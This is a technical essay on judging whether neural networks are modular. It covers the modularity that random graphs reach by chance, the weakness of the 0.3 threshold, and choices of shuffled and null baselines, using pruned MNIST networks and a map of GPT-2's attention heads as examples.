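A report should give the algorithm, the number of runs and their seeds, the best Q and the range, and the number and sizes of the groups. It should also give the adjusted Rand index between all pairs of runs, especially if it interprets particular groups. More runs take little time on a small graph. For a social network of 62 dolphins, McDiarmid and Skerman took the best result from 200 runs of both Louvain and Leiden.

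### How the search exploits chance

The ring has no modules in the ordinary sense, but its Q of 0.42 is above the 0.3 threshold that Newman took as a sign of good structure. Longer rings score higher. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004), in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, put the maximum Q for a ring of n nodes at about 1 − 2/√n, which is 0.94 for 1,000 nodes.

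A ring scores well because each node's neighbours are close together. In a random graph, where every pair of nodes has the same probability p of an edge, a high Q comes purely from chance. Guimerà and colleagues give the example of a graph with 200 nodes and p = 0.02, which has about 400 edges. If we divide the nodes into seven equal groups without looking at the edges, each group contains about 8 edges, and Q is 7×8/400 − 1/7, or roughly 0. But there are so many ways to divide the nodes into seven groups that one of these divisions typically has about 36 edges inside each group. Its Q is 7×36/400 − 1/7 = 0.49.

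They found the number 36 by calculating how many partitions with a given number of internal edges a random graph contains on average, and taking the largest number of internal edges for which this average is at least one. Any particular partition is very unlikely to score well, but the search picks the best of an enormous number. Because of this selection effect, the resulting Q can equal that of a graph with built-in modules.

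The effect is weaker in denser graphs. Suppose we split a random graph into two equal groups without looking at its edges. By chance, a node with 16 edges usually has more edges to one group than the other. The larger number averages 9.6, or 60% of the node's edges. For a node with 100 edges, it averages 54%. Moving each node to the group where it has more edges can raise the share of edges inside the groups, but the possible gain shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of edges per node.

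Moving one node changes which half is better for its neighbours, so these moves interfere with each other. McDiarmid and Skerman avoid this in their 2019 proof by fixing a third of the nodes in each half. They pair off the remaining nodes, one from each half, and swap a pair if this gives the two nodes more edges in total to fixed nodes in their own halves. Even this crude procedure yields a Q of the order of one over the square root of the mean degree (the average number of edges at a node).

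The selection effect also explains why the untrained networks of Filan and colleagues had lower n-cuts than the null model predicts for a fixed partition. The right way to correct for it is to compare the network's best partition with that of a random graph, found with the same algorithm and the same number of runs. McDiarmid and Skerman show that random assignments of neurons to groups have an average Q below 0 in any graph, so almost any partition from a search will beat them. They warn that comparing the best partition with such assignments is likely to give a false positive.

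### Formulas for the chance score

Two formulas estimate the highest Q of a random graph with n nodes and mean degree ⟨k⟩. The earlier one is from Guimerà and colleagues:

$$Q\approx\left(1-\frac{2}{\sqrt n}\right)\left(\frac{2}{\langle k\rangle}\right)^{2/3}$$

They chose this expression to match two limiting cases, and it fitted their simulations of sparse graphs well. Reichardt and Bornholdt proposed a different one in 2006, using results from the physics of disordered magnets:

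$$Q\approx 0.97\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{\langle k\rangle}}$$

For the graph with 200 nodes and mean degree 4, the first formula gives 0.54 and the second 0.48.

McDiarmid and Skerman proved that for large random graphs, when ⟨k⟩ is at least 1 and p is not close to 1, the maximum Q almost certainly lies between a/√⟨k⟩ and b/√⟨k⟩ for some constants a and b. The correct exponent is therefore one half, not two thirds. When ⟨k⟩ is at most about 1, the maximum approaches 1, because the graph splits into many small pieces and a partition into those pieces cuts no edges. When ⟨k⟩ grows without limit, the maximum approaches 0.

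The theorem confirms the rate but not the factor of 0.97. The best proven value of b in the 2025 survey is 3.06, due to Rybarczyk and Sulkowska. For a mean degree of 10, this guarantees only that Q is below about 0.97 (3.06/√10). The formula with the factor of 0.97 is a physicists' estimate that simulations support. It is useful for judging whether a score is surprising, but not for calculating a p-value.

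Real graphs also have nodes of very different degrees. Reichardt and Bornholdt, in *Partitioning and modularity of graphs with arbitrary degree distribution*, extend the estimate to this case:

$$Q\approx 0.97\,\frac{\langle\sqrt k\rangle}{\langle k\rangle}$$

Here ⟨√k⟩ is the average of the square roots of the degrees. If every node has degree 10, the formula gives 0.31. If 90% of the nodes have degree 4 and 10% have degree 64, the mean degree is still 10, but ⟨√k⟩ falls from 3.16 to 2.6 and the estimate falls to 0.25. Reichardt and Bornholdt tested the formula on simulated graphs of 10,000 nodes, some with similar degrees and some with a few very large ones. When divided by ⟨√k⟩/⟨k⟩, the scores from all the graph types followed a single curve. For sparse graphs, the curve lay above the formula's coefficient of 0.97, so the formula underestimates the score that sparse graphs reach by chance.

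### Pruning and the 0.3 rule

Pruning removes edges, so it raises the chance score even if it creates no modules. Filan and colleagues' MNIST networks have 1,818 nodes and about 400,000 weights. The table gives the 2006 formula's values for random graphs with the same number of nodes and edges.

| Weights kept | Mean degree | Estimated chance Q |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 440 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 44 | 0.14 |
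| 2% | 8.8 | 0.33 |
| 1% | 4.4 | 0.46 |

These are rough figures for unweighted graphs without layers, and they assume that no neuron loses all its connections. They still show that a rise in Q from 0.04 to 0.46 during pruning need not mean that modules have formed.

Keeping only the strongest edges of a dense graph has a similar effect. Lee and colleagues keep 10% of the edges between experts. A layer with 64 experts has 2,016 possible edges, so about 200 would remain, giving a mean degree of 6.3. The formula gives such a graph a chance score of about 0.37. Lee and colleagues report Q and also check their groups against a null model, which is the right response to this problem.

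A fixed threshold of 0.3 therefore cannot separate modular networks from random ones. According to the 2006 formula, a large random graph passes it whenever its mean degree is below about 10.5. McDiarmid and Skerman report a proof that every regular graph, in which all n nodes have the same degree r, has a maximum Q of at least 2/r − 2√(6/n). With 100,000 nodes of degree 6, the maximum is at least 0.318, however the edges are arranged. Large random graphs in which every node has degree 3 almost certainly have a maximum Q between 0.667 and 0.790.

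The lower figure for degree 3 comes from a ring through all the nodes, which such a graph almost certainly contains. The ring uses two thirds of the edges. Cutting it into many long arcs, each treated as a group, keeps nearly all of those edges inside groups and makes the expected share tiny, so Q is close to 2/3.

For dense graphs, the threshold is instead too high. At a mean degree of 440, a Q of 0.15 would be well above what is expected from a random graph, but it would still fall below the threshold.

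### The attention heads of GPT-2

Wang's map of GPT-2 small includes a graph of its 144 attention heads and shows how these problems arise in practice. Each pair of heads in different layers has three couplings (values of C), for a total of 28,512. Wang selected 1,051 of them as unusually strong for their type and distance between layers, using a procedure meant to keep false selections to at most 5%. Two heads are linked if at least one of their couplings was selected, and the link's weight is the number selected, from 1 to 3. This leaves 133 heads in one connected graph with 717 links.

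Wang ran Louvain with ten seeds. The partition from the first seed has five groups, with 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads, and a Q of 0.283. Over the ten seeds, Q ranged from 0.264 to 0.285, and one run found six groups. The adjusted Rand index between the first partition and the other nine averaged 0.84, with a minimum of 0.67. The groups are therefore fairly stable, although these comparisons cover only 9 of the 45 pairs of runs.

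Whether a Q of 0.283 is high depends on the density of the graph. The graph of GPT-2's heads has 133 nodes and 717 links, so the mean degree is 2×717/133 = 10.8, and about 8% of all pairs of heads are linked. For a random graph with the same number of nodes and links, the 2006 formula gives an expected Q of 0.97 × √(0.92/10.8) ≈ 0.28, about the same as the score for GPT-2's heads.

This estimate ignores the link weights and the real distribution of degrees. The weights probably raise the chance score. In Reichardt and Bornholdt's calculation, uneven weights increase it by a factor of √⟨w²⟩/⟨w⟩, where w is the weight of a link. With 391 links of weight 1, 318 of weight 2 and 8 of weight 3, this raises the score by about 6%, to 0.30. Large differences in degree would lower it, and some heads have many more links than others. The formula also gives the score of the best possible partition, and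 a Louvain run on a random graph may find one that scores slightly lower.

Wang compares individual couplings with null distributions but, in describing the partition, gives no Q for randomized versions of the graph. Rewiring the 717 links at random many times and running Louvain on each version with the same ten seeds would take little computing and would provide a baseline for both Q and the adjusted Rand index. The index needs a baseline because an algorithm may return similar groups on every run even in a random graph. Without this comparison, the Q of 0.283 is not evidence that the heads form modules.

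Better evidence comes from the group of 30 heads that Wang disabled. It contains all five of the model's main induction heads, which copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. These five were in the same group for all ten seeds. Disabling the other 25 heads removed 72.9% of the model's ability to copy, compared with a median of 2.8% for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

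Much of that effect depends on one of the 25 heads, which attends to the previous token and feeds the induction heads. Disabling only the other 24 removed 13.5%, while disabling one of the five random sets of that size removed 36.1%. The experiment supports a link between the group and copying, but it is weaker evidence that the group contains the right heads. Wang did not test the other four groups this way.

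## Choosing the randomized networks to compare with

The formulas for the chance score treat a network as a random graph with a given number of nodes and edges. A trained network also has uneven weights, which can improve the score without creating modules. A better baseline shares such properties with the real network. The analyst generates many baseline networks, searches each one for groups in the same way as the real network, and compares the scores. The interpretation of any difference depends on which properties the baseline shares with the real network.

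| Baseline | What it keeps | What it destroys | What a better score than the baseline shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random initialization | The architecture and the distribution of starting weights | All effects of training and pruning | Training or pruning changed the score, perhaps only by making the weights sparser or more uneven |
| Training on unlearnable labels | The architecture, training method and pruning schedule | Any pattern that the network could learn | The change depends on fitting the data, and weight updates and pruning alone do not produce it |
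| Layer-wise shuffle | All the weight values in each layer, including the zeros | Which neurons each weight connects, and so each neuron's strength | The arrangement of the weights matters as well as their sizes |
| Topology-preserving shuffle | The same, plus which connections exist | Which of the existing connections are strong | The sizes of the remaining weights fit the groups better than chance |
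| Strength-preserving null | Each neuron's strength, exactly or on average | Which neurons it connects to, and how strongly | The groups are not just a result of some neurons being stronger than others |

The table lists the baselines roughly from weakest to strictest, but the last two preserve different properties. A topology-preserving shuffle keeps the number of connections at each neuron but changes their total weight, while a strength-preserving null keeps the total weight and can change the number. The term $k_ik_j/2m$ in Q is a strength-preserving null model, and *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* treats it as the non-modular baseline. The term doesn't correct for the search over partitions, so the analyst still has to generate whole networks with the same strengths and run the search on each of them.

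The baselines also differ in what they require. Untrained networks need no training, but the analyst has to know how the original network was initialized. Training on unlearnable labels can take as long as the original training. The two shuffles and the strength-preserving null need only the trained weights, so they also work for a single downloaded model.

### A shuffle worked by hand

Each layer of connections in the six-neuron network has two weights of 4 and two of 1. A layer-wise shuffle can place the two 4s in six ways, so the two layers together give 36 equally likely networks. The table shows the lowest n-cut for any division of these networks into two groups.

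| Lowest two-way n-cut | Number of shuffled networks |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 6 |
| 0.48 | 8 |
| 0.72 | 16 |
| 1.00 | 6 |

The original network's n-cut of 0.40 is well below the shuffles' average of 0.66, but six of the 36 shuffles match it. Four of these are the original tracks with some neurons swapped. In the other two, both inputs connect strongly to one hidden neuron and both outputs to the other, so the best grouping splits the network into an early half and a late half. The network has clear tracks by construction, but it is too small for this comparison to distinguish them from chance.

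The shuffles also change the neurons' strengths. Both hidden neurons start with a strength of 10, but after shuffling, their strengths range from 4 to 16. In the most uneven case, all four large weights connect to the same hidden neuron, and the n-cut rises to 1.00. A trained network with its large weights concentrated this way would be less clusterable than most of its own shuffles.

No weight in this network is zero, so the topology-preserving shuffle is identical to the layer-wise one, as it is for any unpruned, fully connected network. If we prune the four weak connections, the two tracks separate completely and the n-cut is 0. Every topology-preserving shuffle then also scores 0, because it can only exchange the remaining weights, which are all equal. The network would score no better than its shuffles, even though it is almost as modular as a network can be. A baseline can therefore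 hide real modules if it preserves the property that creates them.

### Plain networks against untrained and shuffled ones

In 2021, Filan and colleagues made the main comparison of trained, untrained and shuffled networks. For each setting, they trained five plain networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. They trained each network for 20 passes through the data, then for another 20 while pruning it until 90% of its weights were zero. They divided each network into 12 groups and compared its n-cut with those of 50 layer-wise shuffles and 100 untrained networks.

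They repeated the comparison on convolutional networks (CNNs), shuffling the edge weights after building the graph. This changes which channels each filter slice connects but leaves the slice itself intact. The table gives the average n-cuts for networks trained without L1 or L2 penalties, which push weights towards zero and make the results erratic. Dropout means switching off randomly chosen neurons at each training step.

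| Network and data | Training | Untrained | Trained | Shuffles (mean ± SD) | Runs below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, MNIST | No dropout, unpruned | 10.2–10.4 | 10.024 | 10.165 ± 0.035 | 5 of 5 |
| Plain, MNIST | Dropout, unpruned | 10.2–10.4 | 9.97 | 10.30 ± 0.11 | 5 of 5 |
| Plain, MNIST | No dropout, pruned | 10.2–10.4 | 8.880 | 9.183 ± 0.031 | 5 of 5 |
| Plain, MNIST | Dropout, pruned | 10.2–10.4 | 8.350 | 9.247 ± 0.039 | 5 of 5 |
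| Small CNN, MNIST | No dropout, unpruned | 10.90–10.95 | 10.687 | 10.673 ± 0.018 | 0 of 5 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | Dropout, unpruned | 10.90–10.95 | 10.688 | 10.698 ± 0.016 | 0 of 5 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | No dropout, pruned | 10.90–10.95 | 10.462 | 10.034 ± 0.039 | 0 of 5 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | Dropout, pruned | 10.90–10.95 | 10.267 | 10.073 ± 0.039 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | No dropout, unpruned | 8.45–8.63 | 8.189 | 3.819 ± 0.235 | 0 of 5 |
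| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Dropout, unpruned | 8.45–8.63 | 8.844 | 8.283 ± 0.117 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | No dropout, pruned | 8.45–8.63 | 8.133 | 3.603 ± 0.213 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Dropout, pruned | 8.45–8.63 | 6.341 | 7.977 ± 0.206 | 5 of 5 |

All 20 plain networks trained on MNIST without these penalties had a lower n-cut than all of their shuffles, as did all 20 trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. The pruned networks trained on Fashion-MNIST without dropout had an n-cut of 8.687, compared with 9.032 for their shuffles. With dropout, the values were 8.110 and 9.131.

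Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the probability that a connection end leads out of its group. This probability is 70% in the pruned MNIST networks trained with dropout, 77% in their shuffled versions, and about 86% in untrained networks. The trained networks clearly differ from both baselines, but most of their weight still crosses group boundaries.

The shuffles also help separate the effects of pruning and dropout. Without dropout, pruning lowered the n-cut on MNIST from 10.024 to 8.880, a drop of 1.14. The shuffles' average fell by 0.98, so about 86% of the drop would have occurred with randomly arranged weights. In pruned networks, dropout barely changed the shuffle scores (9.247 with it and 9.183 without), but it widened the gap between network and shuffles from 0.30 to 0.90, so it changed how the weights were arranged. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*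 notes that one might have expected dropout to reduce clusterability, because it discourages neurons from relying on only a few others.

The number of groups matters less, as long as it isn't two. Filan and colleagues repeated the test on pruned networks with 4, 7 and 10 groups, using 10 networks per setting and 320 shuffles of each. Nearly all the networks scored better than all their shuffles, but with two groups, none did. The MNIST networks trained with dropout scored slightly worse than their shuffles, at 0.332 against 0.323. This is probably because the best two-way cut runs between early and late layers. A layer-wise shuffle keeps the total weight between each pair of adjacent layers, so this cut scores the same in every shuffled network.

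### Beating one baseline and failing another

The small CNNs in the table had three convolutional layers of 64 channels. Those trained on MNIST without dropout averaged 10.462 after pruning, well below the untrained range of 10.90 to 10.95. But randomly shuffling their weights lowered the average to 10.034, so the trained networks were less clusterable than their shuffled versions. Comparing them only with untrained networks would suggest that training had made them more modular.

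This failure was typical of small CNNs. Across both image datasets and all types of regularization, 13 of the 80 networks beat all their shuffles. All 13 were among the 40 unpruned networks, and 10 of them were trained with an L2 penalty.

Filan and colleagues trained VGG, a deeper convolutional design, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Pruned VGGs trained with dropout had an average n-cut of 6.341 (lower is more modular), which was lower than for both untrained networks and their own shuffles. Adding an L2 penalty to the dropout gave 6.135, and four of those five networks scored lower than all their shuffles. No other type of VGG did so reliably. Unpruned VGGs trained with dropout scored higher than both untrained networks and their own shuffles.

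The most extreme disagreement in the table comes from pruned VGGs trained without dropout. Their average of 8.133 is slightly better than the untrained range of 8.45 to 8.63, but their shuffles averaged 3.603. A score this low is more likely to come from very uneven weights than from excellent modules created by random arrangement. After shuffling, a few large weights can form small groups with relatively little weight connecting them to the rest of the network. Failing the layer-wise shuffle therefore doesn't prove that a network lacks modules, because the shuffle changes the neurons' strengths along with the arrangement of the weights.

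Plain networks can also give conflicting results when compared with untrained networks and with shuffles. In *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, the 2020 study with four groups, ten pruned networks trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 images without dropout had an average n-cut of 2.06. This is below the range of 2.3 to 2.45 for untrained networks but above the shuffles' average of 2.001. Only one of the ten networks beat all 320 of its shuffles, and five scored worse than all of theirs. With dropout, nine of ten networks beat all their shuffles.

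This disagreement can occur even when a network is trained to be clusterable. Filan and colleagues designed a penalty to lower the n-cut, and it reduced the average for small unpruned networks from 10.02 to 8.93. But the shuffles of the penalized networks averaged 8.14, and only one of the ten networks scored lower than all its shuffles. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from a change in the distribution of weights. After pruning, the penalized networks averaged 5.51 and their shuffles 6.31, and seven of the ten networks scored lower than all their shuffles.

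### Learning as against optimization alone

A trained network might score as more modular than untrained ones only because thousands of weight updates tend to produce groups, whatever the data. To test this, Filan and colleagues trained plain networks on images of random pixels, each labelled with a random digit. In the first experiment, they used 60,000 images and trained for the usual 20 passes, which was not enough for the networks to learn any of the labels. In the second, they trained for 1,000 passes, and the networks still did not learn the labels. In the third, they used only 3,000 images and trained for 100 passes before pruning and 100 more during it, which let the networks memorize every label.

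The table gives the results without dropout, alongside those for MNIST.

| Training data | Training accuracy | Before pruning | After pruning | Shuffles of the pruned networks | Runs below all shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, unlearnable, 20 passes | 10% | 10.289 | 9.336 | 9.326 ± 0.046 | 0 of 10 |
| Random, unlearnable, 1,000 passes | 10% | 10.267 | 9.332 | 9.331 ± 0.050 | 0 of 10 |
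| Random, memorized | 100% | 10.093 | 8.746 | 9.154 ± 0.035 | 10 of 10 |
| MNIST | 100% | 10.024 | 8.880 | 9.183 ± 0.031 | 5 of 5 |

Before pruning, the networks that learned nothing had n-cuts within the untrained range of 10.2 to 10.4, even after 1,000 passes, so weight updates alone did not produce groups. Pruning lowered the n-cut by about 0.95, but the pruned networks scored no better than shuffled versions of themselves, so the drop came from having fewer connections.

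This control gives a better idea of how much of the MNIST result depends on learning. The pruned MNIST networks scored about 1.42 lower than the middle of the untrained range. Pruning networks that had learned nothing produced about two thirds of that drop. Comparing a pruned network only with unpruned, untrained ones therefore greatly overstates the effect of learning.

The networks that memorized their labels did have lower n-cuts than their shuffles, although they had received fewer updates. With the paper's batches of 128 images, 100 passes through 3,000 images take about 2,400 updates, while 20 passes through 60,000 take about 9,400. More optimization therefore can't explain the difference. Dropout made memorization harder, and the networks trained with it reached an average training accuracy of only 21%. Six of those ten had lower n-cuts than all their shuffles, with an average of 8.82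 against 8.984 for the shuffles.

Here "learning" means only fitting the training data. The random labels follow no general rule, yet the networks that memorized them had an average n-cut between those of the pruned MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks. A low n-cut therefore does not show that a network has learned real structure in its data, or that its groups correspond to concepts a person would recognize.

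The memorization result also helps to rule out the always-black border pixels as the explanation for the MNIST scores. Training doesn't change the weights from these pixels unless a penalty acts on the weights. A layer-wise shuffle mixes them with weights from the centre of the image, which alone could make a network score differently from its shuffles. The random images have no such borders, but the networks that memorized them still scored better than their shuffles by 0.41.

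The evidence from the 2020 study, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, is less clear. Four of the 20 networks trained for 1,000 passes on unlearnable data scored better than all 320 of their shuffles after pruning, despite having learned nothing. The paper calls this experiment's results somewhat ambiguous. Before pruning, memorizing networks scored 2.464, slightly worse than the untrained range, whereas the 2021 networks with 12 groups scored better than their untrained range. The two studies' results are closer for pruned networks. In 2020, all ten that memorized the data without dropout scored better than all their shuffles, at 1.880 against 2.008.

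Both studies randomized the images as well as the labels. Training on real images with randomly reassigned labels would show whether structure in the images alone is enough to produce groups.

### Which connections survive, and how large they are

A pruned network can score as more modular than its layer-wise shuffles because pruning may have left connections that fall into groups, or because the larger remaining weights may lie within groups. The topology-preserving shuffle distinguishes these explanations by leaving the zeros in place and exchanging only the non-zero weights.

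Filan and colleagues applied both shuffles to pruned networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with and without dropout. In every case shown, the trained network had the lowest n-cut, followed by the topology-preserving shuffles and then the layer-wise shuffles. The gap between the two kinds of shuffle shows that the surviving connections form groups to some extent, regardless of their weights. The gap between the trained network and the topology-preserving shuffles shows that the sizes of the weights strengthen those groups.

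Dropout made the topology-preserving shuffles score much lower than the layer-wise ones. Much of dropout's effect in the pruned networks therefore shows up in which connections survive.

These two contributions are not independent causes, because both depend on the weight sizes after training. Pruning removes the smallest weights, so the pattern of surviving connections roughly reflects which weights training made large, or at least did not make small. The topology-preserving shuffle then rearranges the sizes of the surviving weights.

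A layer-wise shuffle spreads the remaining weights over all the neurons, including those that pruning had disconnected, and so reconnects them to the graph. If an input pixel has 256 possible connections and each has a 10% chance of surviving, the chance that the pixel loses all of them is 0.9²⁵⁶, or about two in a trillion. The trained graph may therefore have fewer nodes than its layer-wise shuffles. The topology-preserving shuffle avoids this problem because it always keeps the same nodes as the original.

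Neither shuffle preserves strength. Suppose all the weights in a layer belong to two neurons, one with ten connections of weight 5 and the other with ten of weight 1. After either shuffle, both neurons would have a strength of about 30 on average. A trained network may therefore differ from both shuffles because its neurons have unequal strengths, and testing for this requires a null model that preserves strength.

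### Baselines in studies from 2025 and 2026

The three more recent studies below use various controls, but none compares a modularity score with both untrained networks and shuffled weights. The two that examine language models compare their scores with neither.

In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning*, Mészáros, Knight and colleagues (2025) trained spiking networks, whose neurons communicate through brief pulses, to classify recordings of spoken digits. Each network had 128 recurrently connected neurons. Each neuron had a position that training could change, and signals took longer to travel between neurons that were farther apart. Some networks were trained with a larger penalty on longer connections.

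The study uses a different baseline for each measure:

- For the weighted clustering coefficient, which measures how often a neuron's neighbours also connect to each other, the baseline is a set of random permutations of the weight matrix.
- For Q after removing the longest 5 to 30% of connections and ignoring the remaining weights, it is a random matrix pruned in the same way.
- For weighted Q, the study gives no shuffled baseline.

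The second comparison affects the conclusion. As Mészáros and colleagues removed connections, Q rose in both types of network. It rose clearly faster than in the random matrix in networks with learned positions, but at about the same rate in networks that learned each delay separately. Without the random matrix, both increases might have looked like evidence of modules.

Weighted Q is harder to interpret. It rose steadily as the length-dependent penalty became stronger, but stronger penalties also left fewer connections, and a search finds a higher Q by chance in sparser networks. Shuffling the trained weight matrices, as the study does for the clustering coefficient, would show how much of the increase exceeds what chance would produce.

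Wang has the more thorough controls for language models, but they apply to the edges. The null model randomly rotates the directions in which one component reads from or writes to the residual stream, but keeps their relative strengths. Like a shuffle, this broadly preserves the sizes of the weights and randomizes what they connect. Untrained models behave as this null model predicts, with only 2 to 3% of head pairs more than two standard deviations above chance and a similar share below. In two Pythia models, 61 to 84% of pairs were above that level within the first thousand training steps for two of the three types of coupling. Couplings clearly weaker than chance appeared later, between steps 1,000 and 4,000.

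These results show that training aligns some pairs of heads and separates others, but not that the heads form groups. A graph can have many edges that each differ greatly from what chance would produce and still have no more community structure than a random graph with the same number of edges.

Bhandari and colleagues also use two random controls elsewhere in their analysis, but neither gives the modularity score expected by chance. When they pruned language models for different sets of questions, the patterns differed from those of random pruning (p < 0.001). This supports the claim that the edges in their graph reflect something about the questions. Their fine-tuning experiment compared skill-related groups with random sets of the same size, which tests whether the groups are useful.

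Both missing baselines would be easy to add to the graph of GPT-2's heads. One would use untrained copies of GPT-2, and the other would use the trained model with each head's matrices randomly rotated. For each network, the analyst would recompute the couplings, keep only the strongest so that the graph had as many links as the original, and run Louvain with the same number of seeds.

Fixing the number of links is important. The original procedure selects couplings that are unusually strong for their type and distance between layers, so it would probably select very few in an untrained network. The resulting graph would be sparse and could have a high Q by chance. Computing the couplings for 50 baseline networks would take only about 13 minutes at the speed of Wang's original map.

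## Correcting for neurons of unequal strength

In a trained network, some neurons usually have much greater strength (total connection weight) than others. A layer-wise shuffle removes most of this difference, because each neuron receives a random mix of large and small weights. With 256 weights per neuron, the relative spread of the shuffled strengths is a sixteenth that of the weights, so if the weights' standard deviation equals their mean, the strengths vary by about 6%. The null term in Q, $k_ik_j/2m$, keeps each neuron's original strength.

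Comparing a network with shuffled versions of itself tests whether its weights are arranged non-randomly, but this could be only because large weights are concentrated on a few neurons. A strength-preserving null model controls for this by testing whether neurons connect to particular partners more strongly than their strengths predict, which is closer to what "module" means.

A shuffle that evens out neuron strengths can also change the Q that a search reaches by chance. In Reichardt and Bornholdt's formula, this chance Q is lower when degrees are uneven. If the same holds for strengths, the shuffle raises the baseline that the trained network has to exceed.

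### A network that strengths explain completely

Suppose a network has two inputs and two outputs, with these absolute weights (rows are inputs and columns are outputs):

$$\begin{pmatrix}16&4\\4&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Each layer has one neuron of strength 20 and one of strength 5, and the total weight is 25. Under a null model that keeps these strengths and allows weight only between the layers, the expected weight of a connection is the product of its neurons' strengths divided by 25. The expected weights are 20×20/25 = 16, 20×5/25 = 4 and 5×5/25 = 1, which equal the actual weights, so every partition scores 0.

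Shuffling the four numbers changes this. The result depends on which number ends up diagonally opposite the 16:

- In one third of the shuffles it is the 1. These networks are the original with some neurons swapped, so their best score is 0.
- In two thirds it is a 4, as in the matrix with rows (16, 1) and (4, 4). Pairing the first input with the first output, and the second with the second, puts 20/25 = 0.80 of the weight inside groups. The inputs now have strengths 17 and 8 and the outputs 20 and 5, so the expected share is (17×20 + 8×5)/625 = 0.608. The score is 0.192, the highest for any partition.

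The shuffles' best scores average 0.128, so a network with no modules looks less modular than its shuffles. The n-cut gives the same ranking. With two groups, the original's lowest n-cut is 1.00, the value expected for a fixed partition, while two thirds of the shuffles reach 0.52.

An analyst might conclude that training had actively mixed the groups, when in fact one neuron in each layer had simply become stronger.

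### Unequal strengths can also imitate modules

The opposite error would be a network without modules looking more modular than its shuffles. Unequal strengths alone cannot cause this in a two-layer network scored this way. Putting all the neurons in one group always scores 0, so every shuffle's best score is at least 0, and a network fully explained by its neurons' strengths can at most tie with its shuffles.

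The error is possible with three layers because a hidden neuron can have large incoming weights and small outgoing ones, or the reverse. A network with the six-neuron layout has no modules if every connection has a weight of 2. If its hidden neurons are ReLU neurons without biases, we can double the weights into neuron 3 and halve those out of it, and do the reverse for neuron 4, without changing what the network computes. Neuron 3 then has incoming weights of 4 and outgoing weights of 1, and neuron 4 has incoming weights of 1 and outgoing weights of 4.

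The division into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} now has an n-cut of 0.40. The network's shuffles are the same 36 networks as in the earlier example, which average 0.66 and never score below 0.40. Six of them score exactly 0.40, so the evidence is weak, but only because the network is small. With 100 neurons in each layer and the same pattern in the two halves of the hidden layer, the n-cut is still 0.40. The shuffles would score about 0.9 or higher, by a rough estimate from the eigenvalue limit, so the network's n-cut would be lower than all of theirs.

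Strengths still explain every weight in this network if we count incoming and outgoing strengths separately. Input 1 has an outgoing strength of 5, neuron 3 has an incoming strength of 8, and the first layer of connections has a total weight of 10, so the expected weight between them is 5×8/10 = 4. Ordinary Q uses each neuron's total strength, which is the same as in the network with two tracks, and gives the division into early and late halves a score of 0.30. A null model for a layered network must therefore preserve incoming and outgoing strengths separately. Fixing the scale of each hidden neuron before building the graph also prevents the error in this example.

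Tiny disconnected fragments can also produce false modules. Suppose a network has no modules except for eleven pairs of neurons, with each neuron connected only to its partner. Dividing the network into these pairs and one group for everything else gives an n-cut of 0. Shuffling the connections links the pairs to the rest of the network and raises the n-cut to that of an ordinary random network. This can happen even if the shuffle preserves neuron strengths, so the analyst has to check the group sizes.

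### Extreme scores in the 2021 study

Filan and colleagues found some very large differences between trained networks and their layer-wise shuffles. The table shows the most striking ones, with n-cuts for 12 groups averaged over five networks. None of these networks scored below all 50 of its shuffles.

| Network and data | Penalty | Pruned? | Trained | Shuffles (mean ± SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
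| Plain, MNIST | L1 | Yes | 10.063 | 2.72 ± 0.33 |
| Plain, Fashion-MNIST | L1 | Yes | 9.94 | 4.59 ± 0.23 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | L1 | Yes | 9.31 | 3.05 ± 0.28 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | None | No | 8.189 | 3.819 ± 0.235 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | L2 | No | 8.548 | 2.104 ± 0.194 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | L2 | Yes | 8.701 | 1.730 ± 0.223 |

The plain networks in the first row classify 98.1% of test images correctly, so training did not fail. Pruning raised their average n-cut from 9.06 to 10.063 but lowered the average for their shuffled versions from 6.50 to 2.72. Taken at face value, these averages would mean that random arrangements of the weights are far more modular than the trained arrangement.

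As with the VGGs discussed earlier, a more plausible explanation is that shuffling scatters a few large weights into small, nearly disconnected fragments. This would happen if training had concentrated those weights on a few neurons, though this is an inference the study did not test.

An artificial example shows that the effect can be this large. Suppose two layers have 256 neurons each. In each layer, ten neurons have a factor of 1 and the other 246 have a factor of 0.01, and every weight is the product of its two neurons' factors. The neurons' strengths completely explain the weights in this network, and no division into 12 groups has an n-cut below 11.

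A layer-wise shuffle scatters the 100 weights of 1 over 65,536 positions. On average, about 46 of them join two neurons that have no other weight of 1. About 82% of such a pair's strength comes from the connection between its two neurons, so treating the pair as its own group adds only 0.18 to the n-cut. Dividing the network into eleven of these pairs and a twelfth group containing everything else gives an n-cut of about 2.0. A null model that preserved each neuron's strength could not produce such pairs, because a weak neuron's total strength is only about 0.12, which is less than a single weight of 1.

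Zhang and Rohe (2018) support part of this explanation in *Understanding Regularized Spectral Clustering via Graph Conductance*. They show that sparse random graphs contain many small trees, each attached to the rest of the graph by a single edge. A tree of g nodes has g − 1 internal edges, so the share of its strength that leads out is 1/(2g − 1). For four nodes this is 1/7, or 14%, so the n-cut would rate this accidental group as better than a real module with 20% of its strength leading out. The number of these trees grows in proportion to the size of the graph, so they can crowd out the real modules.

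These results are for unweighted graphs. A pruned plain network in the 2021 study has about 44 connections per neuron, too many for such sets to be common if all the weights are similar. But if a few weights are much larger than the rest, the graph behaves like a much sparser one.

The spread of the shuffle scores also fits the explanation. If the score depends on which fragments happen to form, it should vary more from shuffle to shuffle. The spread was 0.33 for the pruned L1 networks on MNIST, about ten times the 0.031 for networks trained without a penalty or dropout. Listing the group sizes in the shuffled networks would test the explanation directly by showing whether most groups contain only a few neurons.

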